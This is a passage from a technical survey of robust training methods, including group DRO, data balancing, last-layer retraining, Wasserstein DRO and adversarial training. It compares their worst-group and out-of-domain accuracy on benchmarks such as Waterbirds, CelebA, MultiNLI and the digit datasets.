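| MultiNLI | Default | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

As with other forms of reweighting, the cause is that a network that fits every training example already minimises both the average loss and the worst-group loss. Suppose the average training loss is $\varepsilon$, and group $g$ has average loss $L_g$ and makes up a share $\alpha_g$ of the data. Losses are never negative, so $\alpha_g L_g\le\varepsilon$, which gives $L_g\le\varepsilon/\alpha_g$. For the 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images, the limit is about $86\,\varepsilon$. As training drives $\varepsilon$ towards zero, the worst group's training loss also goes to zero, so group DRO has nothing left to improve.

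On Waterbirds, ERM classified every training image correctly but only 60% of the test images in the worst group. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can happen in a synthetic example with one spurious feature, one reliable feature and 1,200 noise features. The ERM model used the spurious feature to classify the majority examples and the noise features to memorise the minority examples.

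Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. In some runs they raised the penalty on the size of the parameters, to 10,000 times the default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. In others they stopped training early, after one pass through the images or three through the sentence pairs. The two objectives then led to different models. Under the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, while group DRO reached 97.5%, and most of this advantage carried over to the test images. Stronger penalties didn't help BERT, for which only early stopping worked.

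Comparing the two methods within a row of the table overstates the benefit of group DRO, because the regularisation that helps group DRO makes ERM worse. On Waterbirds, early stopping cut ERM's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 6.7%. Sagawa and colleagues also ran a wider search in which each method used its own best settings. Worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ERM and 91.4% for group DRO on Waterbirds, 47.8% and 88.9% on CelebA, and 66.4% and 77.7% on MultiNLI. Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI.

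### Allowing for the size of each group

Even with a strong penalty, a model generalises less well from a small group. In the Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test images for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding a term that grows as the group's number of training examples $n_g$ shrinks:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \Big\{\hat L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}$$

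Here $\hat L_g$ is the training loss of group $g$, and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. The added term doesn't depend on $\theta$, so its gradient is zero, but it adds more to the loss of small groups, which gives them more weight.

The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. The gain was only 1.1 points on CelebA, where accuracy dropped by more similar amounts across the groups. If $C$ is too large, the adjustment overcompensates, and the model does well on the small groups but poorly on the large ones.

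### When reweighting leads back to ERM

Group DRO repeatedly minimises a weighted average of training losses, so it falls under the 2022 theorem of Zhai and colleagues on reweighting. The simplest case, covered above, is a linear model with squared loss, which ends at the same parameters under every weighting. For other models, the result depends on the loss and the architecture:

- For a fully connected network with squared loss, the weights must settle at positive values, the learning rate must be small and training must continue indefinitely. The difference between the predictions of the reweighted network and those of the ERM network then shrinks to zero as the layers become wider.
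- For a linear classifier with logistic loss, no finite parameters bring the loss to zero, so the parameters grow without limit. If the weights settle at positive values, the direction of the parameters approaches that of the max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The weights have no influence on this direction.
- For a wide network with logistic loss, the proof requires a penalty on how far the parameters move from their starting point. If the training loss still becomes very small, the network makes the same predictions as a fixed max-margin model except on inputs close to that model's boundary.

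With squared loss, the theorem also limits how much a penalty can change a network's predictions. If a penalised, reweighted wide network reaches a training loss below $\varepsilon$, its predictions stay within a distance of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of those from plain ERM. Zhai and colleagues repeated their experiment on six images of digits, adding a penalty at two strengths. ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO still converged to the same parameters at a strength of 0.1, but at a strength of 10 they reached different parameters and none fitted the training data perfectly.

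With default settings, both methods reached 41.1% on CelebA, as the theorem would suggest. The Waterbirds result fits less well, because group DRO was 17 points ahead of ERM even though both had perfect training accuracy. The theorem doesn't rule this out for a network of ordinary width.

Zhai and colleagues suggest changing the loss as well as the weights. The loss can require a wider margin on small groups, or it can decline more slowly for examples that the model already classifies confidently. In linear classification, this slower decline lets the weights affect the final classifier.

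### Balancing the groups instead

Training with fixed group weights can sometimes recover the group DRO solution. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed weighting has this solution among its minimisers. For non-convex losses, they give a counterexample with two data points, where the DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0. Even where suitable weights exist, finding them requires solving the DRO problem first.

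In practice, the obvious choice is to give each group the same total weight. When Sagawa and colleagues tried this, worst-group accuracy came close to that of group DRO on two datasets, at 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, equal weighting reached only 64.8%, below ERM.

Idrissi and colleagues made a more thorough comparison. They tried balancing the data by class, which needs only the ordinary labels, and by group. In each case they either drew examples from small classes or groups more often (reweighting) or discarded data until every class or group was as small as the smallest (subsampling). For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of hyperparameters, ran each five times, and chose the combination with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent. It includes Just Train Twice, which guesses the minority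 examples from a first model's mistakes.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| Class reweighting | No | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Class subsampling | No | 82.4 | 79.9 | 64.9 | 51.2 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
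| Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

On the three of the four datasets other than MultiNLI, group subsampling averaged 82.2%, and group reweighting and group DRO both averaged 81.3%, so the worst-case objective brought no clear gain. Subsampling also took only 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO.

Subsampling uses little data. Cutting every Waterbirds group to 56 images leaves 224 of the original 4,795, and a network trained on these did at least as well as one trained with group DRO on all of them. The network had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so it didn't have to learn what birds look like from so few images. Still, Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either these benchmarks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the rest of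 the data.

Discarding examples also avoids the problem that Zhai and colleagues identified. Their theorem requires every training example to keep a positive weight, but subsampling removes examples and so changes the solution that training reaches. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12.0 points for group reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for group subsampling. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers a theoretical explanation for max-margin classifiers on heavy-tailed data, where extreme values are frequent. In its model, a classifier trained on unbalanced data stays close to the spurious solution, and cutting all groups to the same size lowers the worst-group error.

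MultiNLI is the exception. Group DRO reached about 78% there in both sets of experiments, while no form of balancing exceeded 70%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the spurious correlation in MultiNLI is too mild to justify a remedy as strong as balancing. Negation words appear in only 7% of the training pairs, so the model has to learn other features. Subsampling removes the correlation but keeps only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs, whereas group DRO can raise the weight of the rare groups only as far as their losses require.

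The ERM row is also surprising, because a thorough search raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 85.5%, only 1.6 points behind group DRO. The search by Sagawa and colleagues had reached 63.7%. Much of the benefit came from using group labels to choose among trained models. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average validation accuracy instead, group DRO's mean worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell from 80.5% to 65.6%. ERM chosen with group labels reached 73.5%, so on these datasets group labels helped more in choosing a model than in training one.

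### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether ERM fails to learn the right features or only gives them too little weight. They trained an ERM model on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird matched its background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, compared with 94.7% for a model trained on balanced data. The first model could therefore recognise the birds almost as well, but it relied on the original backgrounds when they were present.

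Pretraining on ImageNet could explain this result, so they also trained networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to classify. When the top half predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks used it alone and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Yet a simple classifier fitted to the networks' internal features could identify what the bottom half showed with high accuracy when it was digits or clothing. The classifier did poorly on cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than a 0 and a 1, but it could identify these too when the correlation between the top half and the label was 99% instead of 100%.

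Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), follows from these findings. The developer trains a network with ERM, then replaces only its last layer, fitting the new one by logistic regression on a small dataset with equally large groups. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a last layer on each of ten balanced subsets of the validation data and averaged the ten layers.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
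|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

DFR's worst-group accuracy is within 1.5 percentage points of group DRO's on every dataset except MultiNLI, where group DRO again leads. DFR has no minimax objective and needs no group labels in the training set, but it learns from the validation examples, which group DRO uses only for tuning. These extra examples matter, because fitting the last layer on data the network had already trained on gave clearly worse results.

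Retraining the last layer can't restore information that earlier layers have discarded. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore select features from all layers, and report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Kirichenko and colleagues found a related limit when trying to make an ImageNet model rely less on texture. On images whose shape and texture pointed to different classes, the original model classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images without their normal texture raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with the retrained last layer and to 60.3% with the new network.

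### Doing without group labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so someone has to identify the spurious attribute and mark it in perhaps hundreds of thousands of images or sentences. The labels don't have to be perfect. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the attribute "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

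A developer can also label the groups in a small sample and use a model to predict the rest. Spread Spurious Attribute uses the validation data as the labelled sample, then trains on the predicted groups. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy was 89.0% on Waterbirds, 89.8% on CelebA and 76.6% on MultiNLI, within about 2.5 points of group DRO with full labels on all three. PG-DRO, which Ghosal and Li introduced in 2023, also predicts the groups before applying group DRO, but gives each example a probability of belonging to each group. An image with an ambiguous background can then count partly towards two groups.

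Just Train Twice needs no group labels in training. It trains an ERM model briefly, collects the examples this model gets wrong, and trains a second model on data that repeats those examples many times. The idea is that a briefly trained model relies on the easy spurious feature, so its mistakes should come mainly from the groups where that feature predicts the wrong label.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, work out how well this should go. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and $\epsilon$ the share of predictions in which the first model departs from the spurious feature. The minority's share of the mistakes is then

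$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho=0.95$, as in Waterbirds, and $\epsilon=0.02$, the minority makes up 5% of the data but 72% of the mistakes. If $\epsilon$ rises to 0.10, the minority's share of the mistakes falls to 32%, and most of the examples that the second model sees more often belong to the majority. Mislabelled examples would also end up among the mistakes.

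Just Train Twice improved only slightly on ERM in tests by Idrissi and colleagues. Averaged over their four datasets, its worst-group accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 73.5% for ERM and 76.2% for class reweighting, which is simpler and about twice as fast. Just Train Twice also depends on group labels for tuning, since its average fell by 19.7 points when the researchers chose models without them.

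Garg and colleagues use the same signal but build the guessed groups into the network. Examples that the model classifies correctly go to an "easy" branch of a tree and the others go to a "hard" branch, and each branch can split again. The hard branches collected 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men. On skin images, where coloured patches appear beside some benign lesions, they collected only 47% of the benign lesions without a patch. Worst-group accuracy matched or approached that of the best existing methods. Users can also see which branch a new image falls into, and so whether it resembles the examples that the first model misclassified. Accuracy on the guessed groups determines when the splitting stops, so this choice doesn't require group labels.

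### Larger ambiguity sets and harder tests

Group DRO treats the training examples of a group as a faithful picture of that group, which is doubtful when there are only 56 of them. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, let the adversary change the data within each group as well as the proportions. The set contains the mixtures

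$$\sum_g \beta_g Q_g\quad\text{with}\quad W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

where the shares $\beta_g$ are free, $P_g$ is the training distribution of group $g$, and $W_\infty$ is a Wasserstein distance. The condition means that the adversary may move each example by at most $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$ in the network's feature space, without changing its label. As in the group adjustment, small groups get more protection. On Waterbirds, the adversary may move images in the smallest group about eight times as far as those in the largest.

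Jo and colleagues also designed tests in which the minority group itself differs between training and test data. They created some of these shifts only by splitting the dataset differently, without adding noise or outside data. Existing robust methods failed under these shifts, while theirs stayed accurate. Their method also did better on the standard benchmarks. Its protection depends on $\epsilon$, which the developer must choose, and on whether distances in feature space correspond to realistic changes.

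Jeong, Kahng and Kim (2025), in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, question the use of one classifier for all groups. Their network has a shared feature extractor and a separate final layer, or expert, for each group. If $R_{i,j}$ is the loss of expert $i$ on group $j$, the training objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \Big[\sum_i R_{i,i}(\theta)+\gamma\,\max_{i,j}R_{i,j}(\theta)\Big]$$

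The sum keeps each expert good at its own group, and the maximum penalises the worst pairing of an expert with a group. The group of a new example is unknown, so the model averages all the experts' outputs. With $m$ groups there are $m^2$ pairings, so the four groups of Waterbirds give 16 and the 64 groups in the lipstick experiment would give 4,096.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 85.7% with group DRO to 89.4% on CelebA, and from 84.1% to 86.3% on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds gain is about the size of the variation between runs. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points on CelebA and 1.9 on Waterbirds.

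Gains of this size are hard to interpret because results for group DRO vary so much. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.4% in the best search by Sagawa and colleagues, 87.1% for Idrissi and colleagues and 84.1% for Jeong and colleagues. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) add a penalty to the worst-group loss that discourages the classifier from using differences between backgrounds within a class, and reach 91.2%. Their table gives group DRO 78.6%, a figure taken from the benchmark of Yang and colleagues. The new method is 12.6 points above that figure but slightly below the group DRO result Sagawa and colleagues reported. On CelebA, the gain is 2.4 points over a comparison figure of 89.0%.

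Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO and DFR under conditions closer to those of medical imaging, with little data, a very strong spurious correlation and hardly any minority examples, even in the validation set. They compared both with three methods that use explanations of a model's decisions to correct it. The explanation-based methods generally did better. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds generated counterexamples to the training data. Bender had led the work that introduced this method, so the comparison isn't fully independent. The study also applied group DRO to an already biased model, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used it from the start of training, so the result is weaker evidence about group DRO as they used it.

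Delzer and Bender also describe practical difficulties that don't depend on that ranking. They ran the methods that need group labels once with the true labels and once with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters heatmaps of the image regions behind each decision. The clustering had trouble with complex features and very small groups. The validation set also had so few minority examples that choosing hyperparameters became unreliable. Sagawa and colleagues had avoided this problem on Waterbirds by using a validation set that showed each type of bird equally often on land and on water, and they warned that tuning would probably be harder and noisier without such a set.

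## Wasserstein robustness and adversarially altered inputs

Reweighting handwritten digits on a black background cannot produce a colour photograph of a house number. The adversary can prepare a model for inputs missing from its training data only by changing the inputs themselves. In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) allowed such changes by defining their ambiguity set with the Wasserstein distance. They trained a digit recogniser on one dataset and tested it on four others.

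### Moving probability between inputs

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest total cost of turning one into the other by moving probability:

$$W_c(P,Q)=\inf_{M\in\Pi(P,Q)}\mathbb{E}_{(Z,Z')\sim M}\big[c(Z,Z')\big]$$

Here $c(z,z')$ is the cost of moving one unit of probability from $z$ to $z'$. A plan $M$ specifies how much probability moves from each $z$ to each $z'$, and $\Pi(P,Q)$ is the set of plans that turn $P$ into $Q$.

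Suppose all the training data lie at the point 1 and the transport cost is the squared distance. Moving all the probability to 1.1 has a transport cost of 0.01, and moving a tenth of it to 2 has a transport cost of 0.1. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 around the training distribution contains both resulting distributions, whereas a KL or chi-square set would exclude them because neither 1.1 nor 2 occurs in the training data.

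In classification, researchers usually make the transport cost infinite if the label changes. The adversary can then alter an image of a 3 but not its label, which assumes that the altered image still shows a 3.

### Replacing each example with a harder one

Finding the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball is intractable for a deep network. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, therefore replaced the fixed radius with a penalty $\gamma$ on movement:

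$$\sup_P\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]-\gamma W_c(P,P_0)\big\}=\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]$$

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_z\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}$$

The search over distributions becomes a separate search for each example. The algorithm replaces $z_0$ with the input that maximises the loss minus $\gamma$ times the transport cost from $z_0$, then takes an ordinary training step on the altered example.

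For example, let the loss be $z^2$, the starting point 1, the cost the squared distance and the penalty coefficient $\gamma$ 2. The adversary maximises $z^2-2(z-1)^2$. The derivative, $2z-4(z-1)$, is zero at $z=2$, so the point moves from 1 to 2. The loss there is 4 and the penalty term is 2, so the penalised loss rises from 1 to 2. With $\gamma=11$, the point would move only to 1.1. With $\gamma$ at 1 or below, there is no maximum, because the penalty term grows too slowly to offset the rising loss.

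For neural networks too, the search for the worst input has a single peak if the loss is smooth in the input and the penalty outweighs the loss's curvature. Gradient ascent finds this peak quickly. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which has a kink at zero, and Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst input for such networks is NP-hard. They recommend smooth activation functions instead. Training with their method takes 5 to 10 times as long as ERM.

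### What the certificate guarantees

For a bounded loss, Sinha and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the following holds for every model, radius $\rho$ and penalty $\gamma$:

$$\sup_{W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]+\epsilon_n$$

The left side is the highest expected loss under any distribution within distance $\rho$ of the true distribution $P_0$. The first two terms on the right can be computed from the training sample $\hat P_n$. The last term allows for sampling error, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ but grows with the complexity of the model.

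In the one-dimensional example, leaving out $\epsilon_n$, the certificate for radius 1 is $2\times1+2=4$. This equals the worst-case loss, which the adversary reaches by moving the point to 2. For radius 0.25, the certificate is 2.5, while the worst-case loss is 2.25. The bound is tightest at the radius the adversary reaches under the chosen penalty.

The certificate does not cover distributions outside the ball. Sinha and colleagues also warn that $\epsilon_n$ may be too large for security-critical uses, and they omit it when they plot the certificate. A large ball requires a small $\gamma$, but the function being maximised may then have many peaks, which makes the method a heuristic. In their tests on MNIST's handwritten digits, the method matched or beat other defences against imperceptible changes but did worse against large ones.

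### Generating harder digits

Volpi and colleagues wanted robustness to larger changes, so they measured the cost of a move in the network's own features:

$$c_\theta\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\tfrac12\,\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2^2\quad\text{if } y=y',\ \text{and } \infty \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $g(x)$ is the output of the last hidden layer. A grey digit and a coloured copy can differ in every pixel and still have similar features. The method then builds up a larger training set:

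1. Train the network on the current dataset for 100 steps.
2. Draw images from the dataset and alter each with 15 steps of gradient ascent on the penalised loss.
3. Add the altered images to the dataset with their original labels.
4. Repeat this $K$ times, then continue training on the enlarged dataset.

Later rounds can start from images altered in earlier rounds, so the new images can be further from the originals than a single round would allow.

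The training set contained 10,000 MNIST images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, and the middle columns use a penalty of 1. The last column gives the best result for each dataset across 11 penalties and one to four rounds. These results are optimistic, because someone facing an unknown dataset could not choose the settings this way.

| Test dataset | Contents | ERM | One round | Four rounds | Best of 44 settings |
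|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Photographed house numbers | 28.3 | 28.4 | 33.5 | 34.6 |
| MNIST-M | MNIST digits on colour photographs | 54.8 | 55.7 | 58.4 | 60.1 |
| SYN | Computer-generated digits | 40.6 | 41.8 | 44.1 | 45.0 |
| USPS | Handwritten digits from post | 78.9 | 77.8 | 76.8 | 78.8 |

With two or more rounds, every penalty improved on ERM for the first three datasets, but the model still misclassified about two thirds of the house numbers. On USPS, all 44 settings did slightly worse than ERM. Volpi and colleagues explain that USPS closely resembles MNIST, while their method prepares the model for data less like MNIST.

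Varying the penalty from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{4}$ had surprisingly little effect. Accuracy on house numbers after four rounds stayed between 30.4% and 34.6%, with no clear trend. A penalty of $10^{-6}$ hardly restrains the adversary, so the number and size of the gradient steps probably determined how far the images moved. If so, the gains are weak evidence for the Wasserstein theory behind the method.

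Since nobody can know the right penalty in advance, Volpi and colleagues also trained seven models with different penalties and, for each image, used the prediction of the most confident model. This raised accuracy further, except on USPS. They also compared their method with ADDA, which adapts a model using unlabelled images from the target dataset. ADDA was clearly better on USPS and slightly better on MNIST-M, but worse on SYN, despite having been adapted using SYN images.

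A second experiment used computer-generated street scenes, in which the model had to label every pixel as road, building or another class. The score was the overlap between predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area, averaged over the classes. Models trained on a highway at night and tested on a city in five conditions averaged 11.7 with ERM and 20.5 with the new method. The new method beat ERM in all 50 comparisons where models were trained on highway scenes, but did worse in nine of ten where they were trained on the city in spring.

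### Random filters work better

Later methods did much better on the same digit test. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) passes training images through small filters with random weights. These filters change colours and fine texture but roughly preserve shapes larger than the filter. The method uses no adversary and doesn't need to train the filters.

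*Progressive Random Convolutions for Single Domain Generalization* (2023) compares the methods by average accuracy on the four datasets. ERM scores 52.0%, the method of Volpi and colleagues 54.6% and random filters 74.8%. The paper's own method, which applies the same random filter repeatedly, reaches 81.4%. Xu and colleagues found that even converting all the images to greyscale gave 55.0%, and adding copies made with one fixed filter gave 63.6%.

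The adversarial method also did badly on PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Trained on one style and tested on the other three, it averaged 58.7%, compared with 63.2% for ERM, and it scored lower than ERM for every training style.

Random filters work well here because their designers knew something about the shift. Digits keep their shape across these datasets while colour and texture change, and the filters vary those two properties. An adversary that follows the gradient of the loss doesn't use this knowledge. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) makes a related criticism, that adversarial augmentation can't cover arbitrary styles far from the training data.

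### Adversarial training and generated images

Adversarial training is a closely related method, mainly used to defend against tiny changes that someone has designed to fool a model. It solves

$$\min_\theta\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(\theta;(x_i',y_i))$$

Adversarial training lets each image change by at most $\varepsilon$, measured in the $\ell_p$ norm. An ordinary Wasserstein ball limits the average transport cost instead, so some examples can move far if others move little. With the common choice $p=\infty$ and $\varepsilon=8/255$, every colour value of every pixel can change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Training approximates the inner maximum by taking several gradient steps and returning the image to the permitted range after each one.

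Robustness on test images can get worse during training even as the training loss keeps falling. More data helps, and a diffusion model can generate it. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used generated images without any outside dataset. On CIFAR-10, they raised robust accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under attack, by 4.58 points to 70.69%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it rose by 8.03 points to 42.67%.

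Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, also use the diffusion model's internal features. They give a frozen diffusion model a slightly noisy copy of each training image and record its activations. The classifier receives an adversarially altered copy of the same image, and an extra loss term trains its features to match those activations. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with robust accuracy measured at $\varepsilon=8/255$ for CIFAR-10 and $4/255$ for ImageNet.

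| Dataset and network | Generated images | Ordinary accuracy, before and after matching | Robust accuracy, before and after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | None | 84.6 → 89.2 | 55.3 → 57.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.4 → 95.1 | 71.3 → 72.0 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.4 → 76.3 | 54.3 → 56.4 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model's generative training contributes to the gain, beyond the effect of training on noisy images. When they replaced the model with a similar network trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy in one CIFAR-10 setting fell to 62.6%, below the 63.4% reached without any matching. They also caution that success against standard attacks doesn't guarantee robustness to other threats and may give a false sense of security.

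### Why this robustness often fails to carry over

In tests of image classifiers, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to small adversarial changes didn't imply effective robustness to natural shifts such as new cameras, places and styles. Existing interventions gave little or no benefit on new datasets. Adversarially trained models did have effective robustness on a test built from neighbouring video frames, but ordinary models were still more accurate there.

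*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 ImageNet models and found a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within the same architecture. Pretraining on more data or without labels significantly improved natural robustness.

Adversarial training can even make a model rely more on spurious features. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) proves this for linear regression. As a simplified example, suppose a reliable feature and a spurious feature both equal the target in training. A linear model with weight 1 on the reliable feature fits the data perfectly, and so does one with weight 0.5 on each feature. A perturbation of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ can change the first model's output by up to $\varepsilon$, but the second's by only about $0.71\varepsilon$.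 Adversarial training therefore favours the second model, which fails when the spurious feature changes.

The choice of norm matters. If the adversary can change each feature by up to $\varepsilon$, it can change either model's output by $\varepsilon$, so neither model has an advantage. But if the spurious feature were twice as large, a model could use it alone with weight 0.5, and the adversary could change the output by only $0.5\varepsilon$. This agrees with Moayeri and colleagues' finding that, under this norm, adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features only when they have a larger scale than the reliable ones.

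There are exceptions. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) shows with theory and synthetic data that the per-feature norm can reduce reliance on a spurious feature when its correlation with the label is moderate. When the correlation is very strong, this happens only if the reliable feature is easier to learn. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a benefit on audio.

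Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained models on several domains and found that robustness to adversarial attack extended to an unseen domain, including in a medical application. This result doesn't show whether adversarial training improves accuracy on unaltered images from the new domain.

### How the distance determines the protection

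Shifting an image of a digit sideways by one pixel doesn't change which digit it shows, but it turns some pixels along the digit's edges from black to white. A limit of $8/255$ on the change to each pixel excludes this shift but allows faint noise over the whole image. Pixel distance therefore suits a defence against imperceptible tampering. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains that making a model robust to small perturbations also makes it robust to random noise, but that the distances used to construct attacks don't match many natural distribution shifts.

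A recoloured digit can be closer to the original when distance is measured in learned features rather than pixels. Volpi and colleagues compared the two distances using one round and a penalty of $10^4$, and feature distance gave better results on unseen datasets. The gains over ERM were small at that setting. On house numbers, for example, feature distance reached 30.0% and ERM 28.3%.

Feature distance has its own weakness, because the network that needs protection also defines the distance. If the network relies heavily on backgrounds, moving a waterbird from water to land may change its features so much that a small ball excludes the shift on which the network fails. If the network already ignores backgrounds, the move covers little distance but doesn't raise the loss, so it is no use to the adversary. Using another model's features could avoid this circularity, but someone would have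 to choose a model whose features reflect the expected shift.

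## Large benchmark tests of robust training

The inventors of a new robust method are usually the first to test it, and they choose the datasets and decide how carefully to tune the competing methods. Since 2020, several research groups have instead run many methods on many datasets under one protocol. Robust training has looked less impressive in these tests than in the inventors' own. It helps with some kinds of shift, but no form of DRO has consistently beaten well-tuned ordinary training.

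### Domains absent from training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed, a model for later benchmarks, combined seven image datasets, nine algorithms and three ways of choosing hyperparameters. Each dataset contains several domains, and the model is tested on one it wasn't trained on. When they implemented ERM carefully, it matched the best methods on every dataset. They concluded that a method is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its hyperparameters.

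Group DRO does badly on some of these tests. DomainNet, one of the DomainBed datasets, contains pictures in six styles, including photographs, paintings and quick drawings. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists average accuracies of 40.9% for ERM and 33.3% for group DRO, which was behind on all six styles. The groups are the training domains, so the guarantee covers mixtures of the training styles but not a new style. Group DRO probably does worse because it puts most weight on the hardest training style, which may have little in common with the test style.

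*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reports a smaller deficit in a four-domain comparison, where ERM averaged 78.6% and group DRO 77.9%. Group DRO also trailed on the worst domain, with 70.0% against ERM's 71.1%, although a worst-case method might be expected to lead there.

The WILDS benchmark of Koh, Sagawa and colleagues moved the tests towards natural shifts. But Yang and colleagues point out that it compared only four methods, too few to show which kind of method suits which kind of shift.

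### Four kinds of subpopulation shift

Yang and colleagues built SubpopBench and used it to test 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They tried 16 random combinations of hyperparameters for each algorithm, then reran the best combination with three random seeds.

Their classification of shifts starts from Bayes' rule. They treat an input as a combination of core features $x_c$, which determine the label, and attributes $a$, such as the background of a photograph:

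$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x_c\mid y)}{p(x_c)}\cdot\frac{p(a\mid y,x_c)}{p(a\mid x_c)}\cdot p(y)$$

The factor with only core features should stay the same between training and deployment. The attribute factor and the class frequency $p(y)$ can change, which gives four basic shifts:

- **Spurious correlation:** the attribute factor favours a label in training but not in deployment, as water behind a bird favours "waterbird".
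- **Attribute imbalance:** some attributes are much rarer in training than in deployment, such as comments that mention a small religious group.
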